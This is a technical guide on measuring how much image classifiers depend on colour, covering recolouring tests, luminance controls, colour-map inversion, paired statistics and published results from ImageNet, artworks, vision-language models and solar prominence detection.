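Taking the negative of an image subtracts each channel value from 255. Since the luminance weights add up to 1, each pixel's luminance also becomes 255 minus its old value. A white digit on black turns into a black digit on white, and most of the picture changes from dark to light. A drop in accuracy on negatives is therefore poor evidence that a classifier depends on colour.

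Some colour map swaps change an image more than others. Replacing viridis with magma preserves the order of luminance, because Matplotlib lists both among its maps that get steadily lighter, but replacing viridis with jet does not. A classifier that stays accurate with magma but fails with jet may depend on that order more than on hue. A swap also changes local contrast. Participants in Ware and colleagues' experiment missed faint stripes in the green middle of a rainbow map, but a network may still detect them, because the red values rise steeply and the blue values fall in the middle of jet.

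Reassigning colours between classes makes sense only if colour predicted the class in training. In *Cause and Effect* (2021), one dataset gives each digit its own set of two colours. A test set could give each digit another digit's colours, for example by colouring the 3s like the 7s. Every colour appeared in training, so a drop in accuracy cannot come from unseen colours.

### Separating hue from luminance

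Most of these recolourings change luminance as well as hue. Turning a full-intensity green digit blue reduces its luminance from 150 to 29, so a classifier that fails on blue digits may be failing because they are dim. One check is to keep the digits green but lower the green channel from 255 to 50, which also gives a luminance of 29. If the classifier still classifies the dimmer green digits correctly, dimness alone does not explain its failure on blue.

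The other option is to choose colours of equal luminance:

| Luminance | Red digit | Green digit | Blue digit |
|---|---|---|---|
| 29 | 97, 0, 0 | 0, 50, 0 | 0, 0, 255 |
| 76 | 255, 0, 0 | 0, 130, 0 | 53, 53, 255 |

The colours in the first row are pure but dim. Those in the second are brighter, but the blue has to be paler, with a saturation of 79%.

Photographs need the same correction pixel by pixel. Colour spaces such as YCbCr and CIELAB have one coordinate for lightness and two for colour, so the tester can change only the colour coordinates and convert back to RGB. De and Pedersen did this by setting one colour coordinate at a time to zero. Some of the new colours will need RGB values below 0 or above 255. The software cuts these off at the limit, which changes the luminance, so luminance is worth measuring again on the finished images.

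*Feature salience* (2026) equalises brightness over whole images by reassigning each image's lightness values so that all images have the same distribution of light and dark. It also produces dark and bright test sets, which are a good direct test of dependence on brightness. But the method defines lightness as the average of a pixel's largest and smallest channels, which is the same for pure green and pure blue, so matching lightness does not match luminance.

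Even a perfect luminance match solves only part of the problem, because the luminance weights reflect the human eye's greater sensitivity to green, which a network with random starting weights doesn't share. Moving a digit from the green channel to the blue leaves its channel sum unchanged, whereas the blue digit in the first row of the table has five times the channel sum of the green one. Some pairs of colours match in both luminance and channel sum, such as pure red (255, 0, 0) and a greenish blue (0, 100, 155), which both have a luminance of 76 and a channel sum of 255.

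Hu and Shi (2022), in *Impact of Color Variation on Robustness of Deep Neural Networks*, controlled for brightness and contrast by including black, grey and white, which change both but add no hue. They laid 27 semi-transparent colours over 50,000 photographs, using every combination of 0, 127 and 255 in the three channels. A ResNet-50 scored 85.8% on the original photographs, 81.9% under grey, 79.4% under white and 51.7% under pure green. Green's luminance of 150 lies between that of the grey (127) and the white (255), and all the overlays reduce contrast equally. Brightness and contrast therefore explain perhaps 4 to 6 points of the 34-point drop under green.

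### Undoing a colour map

To swap one colour map for another, the tester needs the measurements behind the image, preferably from the original data. If only the coloured image survives, converting it to grey works for a map such as viridis, where each luminance corresponds to one value. It fails for jet, which gets lighter and then darker again. In jet, the blue (0, 16, 255) and the dark red (128, 0, 0) both have a luminance of about 38, so they become the same grey. On a scale from 10 to 35 °C, the blue stands for about 13.5 °C and the dark red for 35 °C.

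The colours themselves are still different, so an exact look-up table can usually recover the values:

1. Load the table of the original map, which often has 256 colours.
2. For each pixel, find the stored colour with the smallest distance in red, green and blue.
3. Take the position of that colour in the table as the value.
4. Colour the values with the new map.

*Music Signal Processing Using Vector Product Neural Networks* (2017) describes such a nearest-colour search for spectrograms, using MATLAB's "hot" colour map. ColorSchemes, a package for the programming language Julia, has a function for this search, and the function's documentation uses a temperature map as an example. The method works only if the colour map is known and no two values share a colour, as a user named Thomas explained on Matplotlib's mailing list.

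The table also needs enough entries. In one of ColorSchemes' examples, the table contains only black and white, and a medium grey is converted to 0.543 instead of 0.5. On the 10 to 35 °C scale, that would be an error of about 1.1 °C. Labels, axes and damaged pixels need separate treatment because their colours are not in the table. *Viridisify*, a programmer's notebook for converting jet images to viridis, changes only pixels whose colour is "not too far" from the original map.

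Without the colour table, the measurements can't be uniquely recovered from the image. For example, a temperature map drawn in viridis is identical to a map of the reversed temperatures drawn in reversed viridis. Liu, Chen and colleagues (2025), in *Self-Supervised Continuous Colormap Recovery from a 2D Scalar Field Visualization*, trained a network to estimate the colour map and the data together from a single image. These estimates are a poor basis for a test that must leave the measurements unchanged.

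### Measuring the size of a shift

Some recolourings change the pixel values far more than others, and Singh and colleagues used the Jensen-Shannon divergence to compare them. It measures how different two histograms are. If P and Q are the shares of pixels at each intensity before and after recolouring, and M is the average of the two, then

JS(P, Q) = ½ Σ P log(P / M) + ½ Σ Q log(Q / M).

The result is 0 for identical histograms and, with base-2 logarithms, 1 for histograms that do not overlap. Singh and colleagues calculated it for each channel of each training image and averaged the results. One of their datasets was STL-10, a collection of photographs in ten classes.

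| Recolouring | STL-10 | Range over six datasets |
|---|---|---|
| Greyscale | 0.06 | 0.04–0.10 |
| Channel permutation | 0.1 | 0.07–0.15 |
| Negative | 0.3 | 0.27–0.34 |

They chose the permutation over negatives partly because it shifts the histograms less. They also suggest that accuracy may have been higher on grey images than on permuted ones because greyscale shifts the histograms only slightly.

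The divergence is a rough guide, because a histogram ignores where the pixels are and which channel values occur together. If the left half of a picture is pure red and the right half is pure green, swapping the two colours changes every pixel but leaves each channel's histogram unchanged, so the divergence is zero. The divergence also depends on the histogram's bin width and the base of the logarithm, so only values calculated in the same way are comparable.

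### Step 3: Set the controls

The most basic control is to use the same images before and after recolouring. Two different sets of photographs may differ in difficulty, and that could account for some of the difference in accuracy.

The second control is a recolouring that should change nothing. For a colour-map swap, this means converting the jet images to values and colouring them with jet again. For hue rotation, it means converting to HSV, rotating by 0° and converting back. The result is rarely identical to the original. For example, OpenCV, a widely used image library, stores the hue of ordinary 8-bit images in 180 steps, so it rounds every hue to the nearest 2°. If accuracy falls by two points in this control, a two-point fall after the real recolouring is not evidence of dependence on colour.

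A third control shows whether the task is still solvable after recolouring. Blurred edges or merged values could make the images unreadable for any classifier. The tester therefore trains a second network on images in the target colours. If this second network does well, the shapes are still legible and the first network's failure comes from its training. Elavarthi and colleagues tested every training palette against every test palette. They gave the networks the same starting weights, so that any differences in their results would come from the training images. The figures below are for digits, with clothing in brackets.

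| Training images | Tested on green | Tested on red, green or blue | Tested on bands |
|---|---|---|---|
| Green | 99% (91%) | 40% (49%) | 21% (25%) |
| Red, green or blue | 98% (91%) | 99% (90%) | 97% (85%) |
| Bands of all three | 98% (91%) | 99% (90%) | 99% (91%) |

Each column of this grid uses the same test images. On banded digits, accuracy ranged from 21% to 99% depending only on the training colours, so the bands did not make the digits illegible. The effect was smaller for clothing. The network trained on single colours lost several points on banded clothes, although it had seen all three colours. Elavarthi and colleagues suggest this is because it had never seen the colours together in one image.

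The failure also occurs in only one direction. Training on green and testing on bands gave 21%, but training on bands and testing on green gave 98%. The Jensen-Shannon divergence between two palettes is the same in both directions, so it could not have predicted this difference. A test with only one training palette would not have revealed it either.

Each column of such a grid should contain only one palette where possible. Separate columns for red, green and blue would have shown at once that the 40% in the first row combines near-perfect results for some colours with chance results for others.

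A tester looking for colour shortcuts should confirm that the recolouring test can detect one. *Beyond Perfect Scores* (2026) adds an adjustable shortcut to FashionMNIST. It multiplies each image's channels by random factors that average 0.5, except that the red factor has a higher average in five of the ten classes. This higher average sets the shortcut's strength and ranges from 0.55 to 0.85 in steps of 0.05. The green and blue factors have a standard deviation of 0.03. If red varies as much, a rule using only the red factor would place about 80% of images in the correct group of classes at the weakest setting and 95% at the next. Running the recolouring test on networks trained at each setting shows how strong a shortcut must be before the test detects it.

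Models that take a written prompt as well as an image also need to be tested with and without colour words in the prompt, since the word "red" could matter as much as the colour in the image. *Vision-language classification of Torsades de Pointes risk from pseudo-coloured ECG images* tests all four combinations of coloured or colourless heart tracings with prompts that do or do not mention colour. Coloured images improved the results by almost the same amount with either kind of prompt, and mentioning colour made almost no difference.

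### Step 4: Choose the numbers of images, runs and palettes

Because the same images appear before and after, the right statistical test is a paired one. McNemar's test, which dates from 1947, uses only the images on which the classifier was right once and wrong once. Raschka (2018), in *Model Evaluation, Model Selection, and Algorithm Selection in Machine Learning*, explains it for two models on one set of images, and it works equally well for one model on two versions of the images. Here is an invented example with 500 images:

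| | Right after recolouring | Wrong after recolouring | Total |
|---|---|---|---|
| Right before | 420 | 40 | 460 |
| Wrong before | 10 | 30 | 40 |
| Total | 430 | 70 | 500 |

Accuracy fell from 92% to 86%. In the terms of *Repairing LLM-Generated Specifications with Deterministic Diagnosis* (2026), which applies the test to a different task, there are 40 breaks and 10 fixes, and the change in accuracy is

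(fixes − breaks) / N = (10 − 40) / 500 = −6 percentage points.

If recolouring made no difference to accuracy, breaks and fixes would be equally likely. The test statistic, with the usual correction for whole numbers, is

χ² = (|breaks − fixes| − 1)² / (breaks + fixes) = 29² / 50 = 16.8.

The p-value is about 0.00004, so a split at least this uneven would occur by chance about four times in 100,000.

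The formula is unreliable when few answers change. *Calibrated Tree-Neural Fusion for Fine-Grained Vegetation Community Classification* (2026) switches to an exact calculation when breaks and fixes together number fewer than 25. Suppose the invented test had only 100 images, with 8 breaks and 2 fixes. Accuracy would again fall by 6 points, but the exact p-value is the probability of a split of 8 to 2 or worse in ten coin tosses:

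p = 2 × (45 + 10 + 1) / 1,024 = 0.11.

The exact test tends to give p-values that are too large with small samples. The mid-p version, preferred in *Counterfactual Explanation Algorithms for Behavioral and Textual Data* (2019), subtracts the probability of the observed split, here 45 / 1,024, and gives a p-value of 0.07. With either version, 100 images are too few to establish a 6-point drop.

To plan the sample, let d be the share of images whose result changes and δ the change in accuracy. The 95% margin of error is then roughly

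1.96 × √((d − δ²) / N).

In the example with 500 images, d is 0.10 and δ is −0.06, so the margin is 2.7 points. Reducing it to 1 point would take about 3,700 images. A hundred images are enough to show a fall in accuracy from 99% to 10%, but a confusion matrix needs more because it divides the images among its rows. The images must also be independent, so twelve hue rotations of 500 photographs count as 500 images, not 6,000.

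With enough images, even a trivial drop in accuracy can give a very small p-value. McNemar's test also does not cover the variation between training runs, because it compares the answers of networks that are already trained. This variation can be much larger on recoloured images. When Singh and colleagues trained networks from scratch on photographs of flowers, the standard deviation between runs was 0.72 points in the original colours and 4.81 in greyscale, probably because behaviour on unfamiliar colours depends partly on the random starting weights. With a standard deviation of 4.81 points, three runs determine the average only to within about 12 points, and ten runs to within about 3.4. Three runs may be enough to show a collapse, but comparing two training methods takes more runs.

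The choice of palette also affects the result. Under Hu and Shi's 24 overlays that were not black, grey or white, the ResNet-50's accuracy ranged from 75.6% to 49.3%. A test with a single overlay could have shown a loss of 10 points or of 37. For a claim about one known change, such as jet to parula, the tester needs only the new palette. For a claim about colour in general, the tester should draw many palettes by a fixed rule and report the average, the spread and the worst result.

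Testing many palettes also raises the chance of a false alarm. Raschka describes Cochran's Q, an extension of McNemar's test that checks whether accuracy differs among three or more sets of answers. If accuracy differs, the tester can then compare pairs using a stricter threshold. The Bonferroni correction divides the threshold by the number of tests, so for twelve palettes 0.05 becomes about 0.004.

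### Common mistakes

Saving recoloured images as JPEG files alters the colours again. JPEG compression discards fine detail and usually stores colour at a lower resolution than brightness, so colours bleed across edges. In a false-colour image, this produces colours that are not in the colour map. Saving the images as PNG files avoids the problem. If the originals are JPEGs, saving the unchanged images in the same way as the recoloured ones at least damages both sets equally.

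Another mistake is to rescale the recoloured images with their own channel means and standard deviations. As with the tinted training images described earlier, this can turn an even tint back into grey, removing the colour change the test was meant to apply. The rescaling must use the same numbers as in training. Batch normalisation, a common type of layer that rescales a network's internal features, should likewise use the averages stored in training during the test, not new ones from the recoloured images.

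Testers also sometimes use the test palette to choose among the many versions of a network that training produces. Picking the version that scores best on the recoloured images makes the result too optimistic. Testers should instead choose using held-back images in the training colours, or an extra palette that is not used in the final test.

A recolouring can be so strong that people also misclassify the images. De and Pedersen cite earlier work in which exchanging colour histograms between images could change their correct labels. Testing a network trained on the target colours may not reveal this problem, because the network can learn from differences too faint for people to see. A better check is to have a few people label about a hundred recoloured images without seeing the originals. If they disagree with the original labels much more often than they do for unchanged images, the recolouring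 has altered more than the colours.

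## What to expect from classifiers of ordinary photographs

Recolouring ordinary photographs usually lowers a classifier's accuracy, but seldom to near zero. In the most recent large comparison, from September 2026, a standard network's accuracy fell from 73.9% to 62.4% when colour was removed from the photographs.

### ImageNet in greyscale and under hue rotation

*The Shape of Events* makes that comparison using ImageNet, a collection of about 1.3 million training photographs in 1,000 classes, where guessing would score 0.1%. The nine networks are all versions of a ResNet-34, a ResNet with 34 layers, and differ in their training. Several learned to imitate the outputs of another network, such as one that received only recordings from an event camera, which registers changes in brightness but not colour.

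The hue test used ten angles from 0° to 324°. The published averages include the unrotated photographs at 0°, which makes the losses look smaller, so the last column below leaves them out. For the ordinary network, the calculation is (10 × 61.8 − 73.9) / 9 = 60.5.

| Training | Original colours | Greyscale | Rotated hues |
|---|---|---|---|
| Ordinary | 73.9% | 62.4% | 60.5% |
| Imitating an ordinary network | 74.7% | 63.0% | – |
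| Imitating a greyscale network | 74.6% | 69.5% | – |
| Imitating a black-and-white network | 64.8% | 56.2% | – |
| Partly imitating an event-camera network | 69.7% | 64.6% | 64.9% |
| Only imitating an event-camera network | 53.5% | 52.6% | 52.3% |
| With random noise added to images | 74.4% | 63.3% | 61.3% |
| With images altered to mislead the network | 66.0% | 49.5% | 48.9% |
| With extra photographs in the style of paintings | 72.2% | 62.5% | 61.2% |

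The ordinary network lost 11.5 percentage points in greyscale and an average of 13.4 under hue rotation. The researchers trained each version only once, so differences of a point or so between rows may be due to chance.

A classifier whose accuracy drops only slightly after recolouring can still be inaccurate. The network that only imitated an event-camera network lost 0.9 points in greyscale but still labelled fewer grey photographs correctly than the ordinary network did. A test report should therefore give the accuracy after recolouring as well as the drop.

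Adversarial training, which trains a network on images altered to mislead it, increased dependence on colour. The network trained this way lost 16.5 points in greyscale and 17.1 under hue rotation. The paper suggests that such training discourages the use of fine texture, which leaves the network more reliant on colour.

Longer, more elaborate training helped the ordinary network only a little. Its accuracy rose to 75.9% on the original photographs and 64.0% on the rotated ones, a loss of 12.0 points instead of 13.4.

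### Paintings

Colour should matter more in art, where a painter's palette can be evidence of authorship. In *True Colours* (July 2026), de Rooij tested this on about 79,000 works from WikiArt, an online art collection. The classifier was a vision transformer, a network that cuts an image into patches and relates every patch to every other. It had already been trained on photographs, and de Rooij added only a final layer for each of three tasks: naming the artist, the style and the genre (such as portrait or landscape).

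| Task | Greyscale | Hue shift | Colour overlay |
|---|---|---|---|
| Artist (118 classes) | 40.0% | 42.2% | 27.6% |
| Style (22 classes) | 35.5% | 39.6% | 32.8% |
| Genre (11 classes) | 58.4% | 59.1% | 53.6% |

These accuracies cover the whole collection, including the 70% used for training, so they would probably be lower on new works. The hue shifts ranged from 20° to 340°. At 20°, where the pictures looked almost unchanged to de Rooij, accuracy was about 65% for artists and 55% for styles. Both figures fell as the angle grew to about 100° and then levelled off near 40%. With the 20° results as a rough baseline, a large hue shift lowered accuracy by about 25 percentage points for artists and 15 for styles.

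The overlays covered each picture with a random colour at 40% to 80% opacity. They also reduced contrast, so colour may not explain the whole loss. Many works in the collection had no colour, and greyscale conversion and hue rotation leave them unchanged, which makes the average drop too small. A tester can avoid this by removing colourless images first, as De and Pedersen did with ImageNet.

Genre depends mainly on what a picture shows, and genre scores fell least. A lower score for artists and styles after a large hue shift is not necessarily a fault, because the original colours helped identify them.

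### Vision-language models

Vision-language models answer written questions about images. In *ColorBench*, Liang, Li and colleagues (2025) tested 32 of these models on 493 photographs, with questions whose answers did not depend on colour. They made nine recoloured versions of each photograph by shifting hues by 90°, 180° or 270° in one of three areas: the whole image, the part the question was about, or the largest other region. A photograph counted towards a model's score only if the model answered correctly for the original and all nine versions.

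Scores ranged from 38.7% for LLaVA-OV-0.5B, a very small model, to 86.2% for the much larger InternVL2.5-78B. GPT-4o scored 46.2% and Gemini 2 Flash scored 70.7%. All these models date from early 2025 or before, and current ones are much more capable, so the scores are mainly useful as an example of how to run such a test.

The scores are not comparable with the accuracies above. If GPT-4o got all ten versions right for 46.2% of the photographs, its average accuracy over all versions could be as low as 46.2%, if it got every version of the others wrong. It could also be as high as

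46.2% + 0.9 × 53.8% = 94.6%,

if it made only one mistake on each of the others. The score also doesn't separate colour errors from other errors, because a model that misreads the original photograph fails before any recolouring.

Asking GPT-4o to reason step by step raised its score by 23.7 points, to 69.9%. Liang and colleagues interpret this as greater robustness to colour. But reasoning may only have prevented occasional mistakes unrelated to colour, and a photograph counts as a failure if any of its ten answers is wrong. Asking the same question ten times about the unchanged photograph would show how many failures occur without any change of colour.

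### Earlier results, 2020 to 2023

In 2020, Singh and colleagues trained a ResNet-18 on six collections of photographs and tested it on original, grey and channel-switched images. The figures in brackets are for networks that started from weights already trained on ImageNet, a practice called pretraining.

| Collection | Original | Greyscale | Switched channels |
|---|---|---|---|
| STL-10 (10 classes) | 70% (88%) | 64% (81%) | 52% (73%) |
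| Pets (37 breeds) | 69% (89%) | 48% (72%) | 32% (62%) |
| CIFAR-100 (100 classes) | 59% (61%) | 30% (34%) | 23% (32%) |
| Tiny ImageNet (200 classes) | 41% (48%) | 19% (24%) | 15% (22%) |
| Flowers (102 species) | 92% (97%) | 17% (65%) | 10% (56%) |
| Birds (200 species) | 61% (77%) | 12% (31%) | 6% (18%) |

Pretraining did not change the order of the three results. It helped most with flowers, where the network kept 67% of its original accuracy in greyscale with pretraining and 18% without it. On STL-10, the network kept about 91% either way.

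In 2021, De and Pedersen tested a wider range of networks, applying 15 colour changes to 49,101 ImageNet photographs. The table shows five of the networks. AlexNet, from 2012, is the oldest, and EfficientNet-B7 is a much larger version of EfficientNet-B0.

| Network | Original | Newspaper colours | Greyscale | Green only | Blue only |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| AlexNet | 56.7% | 38.4% | 32.6% | 4.6% | 0.9% |
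| VGG19 | 72.4% | 63.2% | 57.3% | 32.5% | 9.6% |
| ResNet | 78.3% | 71.6% | 67.4% | 44.4% | 18.6% |
| EfficientNet-B0 | 76.8% | 70.6% | 66.5% | 51.3% | 18.0% |
| EfficientNet-B7 | 84.8% | 81.3% | 79.7% | 76.1% | 61.6% |

The second column gives results for photographs limited to the colours that newspaper printing can reproduce, a mild and realistic change. AlexNet lost 18 points, but EfficientNet-B7 lost fewer than 4. The last two columns give results for photographs with only one channel kept, which also darkens the image.

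The greyscale column comes from setting the HSV saturation to zero. Each pixel then takes the value of its largest channel, so pure blue becomes white. The weighted conversion that Singh and colleagues used turns the same blue nearly black, so two results labelled "greyscale" may come from quite different images.

In 2023, Mertens, Yargholi and colleagues, in *Color-Dependent Prediction Stability of Popular CNN Image Classification Architectures*, rotated the hues of ImageNet photographs in steps of 10°. Averaged over all rotations, performance fell by these shares of its original level:

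| Network | Average relative drop |
|---|---|
| AlexNet | 41.5% |
| VGG16 | 22.9% |
| ResNet-18 | 21.4% |
| DenseNet-161 | 14.3% |
| ResNet-50 | 11.3% |

The drops are relative, so a fall from 50% to 40% would count as 20%. The ordinary ResNet-34 of 2026 lost 13.4 points out of 73.9, or 18%, which lies between the results for the smaller ResNet-18 and the larger ResNet-50. Most of the drop occurred within the first 30° of rotation, and performance levelled off at about 80°. Changes in saturation caused a much smaller relative drop, averaging 4.0%.

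The two groups disagree about what causes colour dependence. Singh and colleagues found that four architectures (network designs) responded alike on each dataset and concluded that the dependence comes mainly from the dataset. Mertens and colleagues compared networks of the same design trained on ImageNet, on a version of it with altered textures, and on photographs of places. These networks responded similarly to colour changes, so the group attributed the sensitivity to the architecture.

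The nine ResNet-34 networks are evidence against the second view, because they have the same architecture but kept anywhere from 75% to 98% of their accuracy in greyscale. The three training collections in the 2023 experiment were also all large and varied, and colour may have been about equally useful in each. Network size may still matter, since the larger EfficientNets lost less accuracy than the smaller ones.

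### Why the drops are smaller than on coloured digits

The green-digit network failed because training never adjusted its first-layer weights for red and blue. Photographs contain red, green and blue in many proportions, so training adjusts the weights for all three channels. Many classes, such as cars and mugs, also vary widely in colour, so a network can classify them more accurately if it learns their shapes.

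Recolouring also changes most photographs less than it changes images with strong colours. Rotating the hue in HSV keeps a pixel's largest and smallest channel values. It changes only which channels have those values and where the third value lies between them. So if a greyish pixel's channels are between 180 and 200, none of them can change by more than 20, while a channel in a pure green pixel can change by 255.

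Another reason is colour jitter, a common training technique that randomly changes the hue, saturation, brightness and contrast of the training images. The ordinary ResNet-34 was trained with a related routine that sometimes alters saturation and brightness. De Rooij suggests that jitter in the vision transformer's original training may explain why the model handled hue shifts better than overlays. In Singh and colleagues' experiments, adding jitter raised the pretrained flower network's accuracy on switched channels from 56% to 76%.

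Without these protections, accuracy on photographs can also nearly collapse. The flower network without pretraining or jitter fell from 92% to 10%. It had only about 60 training images per species, and the bird network had about 30. Colour also helps identify species in both collections, so part of the loss comes from missing information that a person would also use.

### Changed predictions and wrong predictions

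A classifier can change its answer without becoming less accurate. Mertens and colleagues therefore measured prediction stability, the share of images that get the same label before and after recolouring, whether or not the label is correct. Three kinds of change reduce it:

changed labels = breaks + fixes + changes from one wrong label to another.

The earlier invented example had 40 breaks, 10 fixes and 30 images that were wrong both times. If 12 of those 30 moved to a different wrong label, 62 of the 500 predictions (12.4%) changed, while accuracy fell by 6 percentage points.

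Networks in the 2023 experiments changed their labels more often on images they had originally misclassified. These changes do not affect accuracy when the new label is also wrong. Mertens and colleagues also report that the changes often went beyond a swap between the network's top two labels.

Measuring stability does not require correct labels, so a tester can use unlabelled images from the place where the classifier will work. Stability cannot replace accuracy, however, because a classifier that answered "dog" to every image would be perfectly stable.

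### Texture, shape or colour

Researchers have long disputed what these networks use to recognise objects. Geirhos and colleagues (2019), in *ImageNet-trained CNNs are biased towards texture*, made images that combined the shape of one object with the texture of another, such as an aeroplane with the surface of a clock. People mostly classified the images by shape, while convolutional networks more often classified them by texture. *The Shape of Events* repeats this test. The ordinary ResNet-34's answer matched the shape in 21% of the cases where it matched either the shape or the texture, compared with 96% for people.

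Burgert, Stoll and colleagues (2025), in *ImageNet-trained CNNs are not biased towards texture*, argue that a network's preference between conflicting cues does not prove that it relies on the preferred one. A network may follow a texture because it is more prominent in the artificial image, even if it depends more on shape in ordinary photographs. They also criticise the images because the texture often filled the background as well as the object, and included colour and pieces of outline. People answered by clicking on silhouettes, which may have drawn their attention to shape.

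Their alternative is to weaken one cue at a time and measure how much accuracy remains. They tested 20 people and 12 networks on 800 photographs in 16 broad categories. They disrupted shape by cutting each photograph into a grid and shuffling the pieces, and reduced texture by smoothing fine detail while keeping the main edges. The table shows the share of original accuracy that remained.

| | Shuffled 3 × 3 | Shuffled 6 × 6 | Smoothed | Greyscale |
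|---|---|---|---|---|
| People | 97% | 76% | 98% | 99.9% |
| ResNet-50, basic training | 83% | 28% | 80% | 92% |
| ResNet-50, modern training | 94% | 62% | 87% | 95% |
| CLIP, trained on captioned images | 96% | 76% | 95% | 98% |

Burgert and colleagues conclude that convolutional networks rely mainly on local shape, meaning the outlines of an object's parts, and that better training reduces this reliance.

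The objection to the 2019 experiment is sound, but the new ranking of cues is less certain because the treatments did not weaken the cues equally. By the researchers' measures, a typical smoothing left about 52% of the texture, while shuffling a 6 × 6 grid left only 18% of the shape. Shuffling also creates artificial edges between the pieces. The much larger loss after shuffling may therefore partly reflect a harsher treatment.

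Greyscale conversion removes all hue and saturation, so its results are easier to interpret, but they probably understate the usual loss of accuracy. The researchers chose mostly photographs that a ResNet-50 had classified with high confidence, and 16 broad categories are easier to tell apart than 1,000 narrow ones. On the full ImageNet test, the ordinary ResNet-34 kept 84% of its accuracy in greyscale.

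Recolouring can show how much a classifier depends on colour, but not whether it relies on shape or texture, because it leaves outlines and most surface patterns in place. It also shows that a classifier can prefer shape and still depend on colour. The ResNet-34 trained with extra photographs restyled as paintings chose shape over texture 43% of the time, twice as often as the ordinary network, but scored almost the same in greyscale. The adversarially trained network chose shape most often, at 57%, and lost the most accuracy when colours changed.

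Burgert and colleagues also weakened two cues at once. Networks trained on ordinary photographs did best when shape was left, worse with only texture and very badly with only colour. Networks trained on satellite and aerial images depended more on texture. Most of those trained on medical images lost much of their accuracy in greyscale, because diagnosis often depends on colour.

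## What to check when images use false colour

Spectrograms, thermal images, maps of the cornea and many telescope images are in false colour, which means that a colour map assigns a colour to each measured value. The colour adds nothing to that value, unlike in a photograph of a bird, where colour can be evidence of the species. A classifier that ignored the choice of colour map would therefore lose no information. Some telescope images are an exception, because astronomers put a different measurement in each of the three channels, so the colours do carry information.

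Colours also change more abruptly in false-colour collections. Photographs vary in colour from one to the next, but false-colour images in a collection often share a single colour map, so a new software default changes the colours of every later image.

### A solar detector that depended on the red channel

Solar prominences are clouds of relatively cool gas suspended in the Sun's hot outer atmosphere. NASA's Solar Dynamics Observatory satellite photographs them in extreme ultraviolet light. Each pixel records one brightness, and the usual colour map for this wavelength makes faint areas red and brighter ones yellow. *A Robust Deep Learning Framework for Prominence Detection through Composite Feature Representations* (Birch, Régnier and Morton, 2026) used 2,924 of these images, with 9,236 labelled prominences, to train and test YOLOv5, a detector that draws boxes around objects instead of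 giving the whole image one label. A box counted as correct if its overlap with a labelled box was at least half the total area the two boxes covered.

To find out whether the detector depended on colour, the researchers adapted the channel test of Singh and colleagues. They first copied one colour channel into all three, using 15 randomly chosen test images. The detector drew some correct boxes on the red-channel copies but none on the green or blue ones. The green copies usually produced the most false alarms.

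This result alone is weak evidence of colour dependence. The green channel contains mostly the Sun's disc and other bright areas, and the blue channel only the very brightest, so most of the prominence material is missing from both. Birch and colleagues say that these channels hold too little information to detect prominences, so a detector trained on green copies might have failed too.

Their second test is more informative because it kept all three channels and changed only their order. The detector did best when red stayed first and worst with the order green, blue, red. Birch and colleagues conclude that the detector works best when the first channel carries the most information and the second carries the next most. That fits most of the results, but the detector also produced some correct boxes with the order blue, green, red, which puts red last.

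Fifteen images are too few to rank the five new orders reliably, because differences of a few boxes between channel orders could easily be due to chance. The full test set had 951 labelled prominences in 292 images, so 15 typical images would contain about 49. Finding none of 49 is strong evidence that the detector nearly always fails on green and blue copies, because a detector that could find 6% of them would miss all 49 only about one time in twenty.

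The results are also hard to compare with those for classifiers. A detector reports a box only if its confidence exceeds a threshold, which was 0.4 in the main evaluation. A recolouring that lowers a box's confidence from 0.45 to 0.35 therefore turns a correct detection into a miss, whereas a classifier would still label the image. The detector also has only one class of object, so it cannot confuse one class with another.

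The detector came to depend on red even though Birch and colleagues had randomly varied the hue of the training images to prevent this. The way YOLOv5 varies hue may explain why. Its standard code multiplies each hue by a random factor, which at their setting lies between 0.5 and 1.5. This can move yellow, at 60°, to anywhere between 30° and 90°, but it leaves pure red unchanged because red is at 0°. The faint prominences were nearly pure red, so their colour would hardly have changed. Adding a random angle to each hue instead would have changed it. Looking at a few of the altered training images is a quick way to find such a problem.

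Birch and colleagues then built a replacement from the satellite's original measurements. Its three channels contained the plain brightness, a version processed to bring out fine structure, and the brightness with the Sun's disc removed. They also corrected for the camera's gradual loss of sensitivity. The two detectors had similar results on the full test set:

| Training images | Correct boxes | Missed prominences | False alarms | Precision | Recall | mAP@50 |
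|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Coloured images | 712 | 239 | 339 | 68% | 75% | 0.755 |
| Rebuilt from raw data | 741 | 210 | 372 | 67% | 78% | 0.749 |

The last column gives a standard summary score for detectors. With one class, it is the area under the precision-recall curve produced by varying the confidence threshold. The coloured version scored slightly higher, so anyone choosing by this score would have picked the detector that depended on the red channel. The score could not reveal this dependence because the test images had the same colour map as the training images.

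The score also understates the replacement's performance, because people labelled the prominences on the coloured images, where many faint ones are hard to see. After inspecting a sample, Birch and colleagues estimated that about 74% of the replacement's 372 false alarms were real prominences without a label, which would raise its precision from 67% to 91%. They gave no estimate for the coloured version, so the corrected figure does not show which detector is more precise. The replacement was also a smaller network, so colour was not the only difference between the two detectors.

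The replacement probably also depends on the order of its channels, but each channel now has a fixed physical meaning that does not change with the plotting software.

### Choosing a colour map and changing one

Which false-colour map to train with is a separate question from what happens to a trained network when the map changes. Most published comparisons address only the choice of map.

The largest of these comes from computer security. In *Wavelet Selection and Employment for Side-Channel Disassembly*, Gwinn, Matties and Rubin (2021) measured a small processor's power consumption to work out which of 11 instructions it was running. They turned each measurement into a coloured picture of its frequencies over time, which they gave to a convolutional network. They tried 176 colour maps from Matplotlib, training networks separately for each, with two runs per map.

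| Type of colour map | Number of maps | Average accuracy | Standard deviation between maps |
|---|---|---|---|
| Cyclic (the two ends match) | 6 | 92.1% | 0.42 |
| Diverging (two colours from a neutral middle) | 28 | 92.1% | 0.30 |
| Miscellaneous | 32 | 91.7% | 0.96 |
| Sequential (steadily lighter or darker) | 86 | 91.5% | 0.60 |
| Qualitative (distinct colours for categories) | 24 | 76.9% | 3.16 |

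Gwinn and colleagues concluded that the choice of colour map hardly matters if qualitative maps, which are meant for categories such as countries or political parties, are excluded. Matplotlib's qualitative maps have only 8 to 20 colours, so many values get the same colour, and neighbouring values can get unrelated ones. With the other types, a network can learn what the colours stand for. The researchers switched to greyscale because it needs less memory and trains faster.

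Sainsbury-Martinez, Tremblin and colleagues (2023) came to a different conclusion in *Characterising The Atmospheric Dynamics Of HD209458b-like Hot Jupiters*. They trained networks to recognise features such as hot spots in simulated temperature maps of giant planets close to their stars, then retrained them with every Matplotlib colour map and compared the confusion matrices. Many colour maps gave similar results, but jet was particularly poor, and viridis, inferno and plasma also did poorly. Single-hue colour maps, such as greys or reds, worked best, and diverging ones did about as well.

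They explain that jet's abrupt colour changes exaggerate some temperature differences and hide others. They object to viridis because it runs through many colours. Two planets with the same pattern but different temperatures look much alike in shades of grey, but in viridis one might be mostly blue and the other mostly green.

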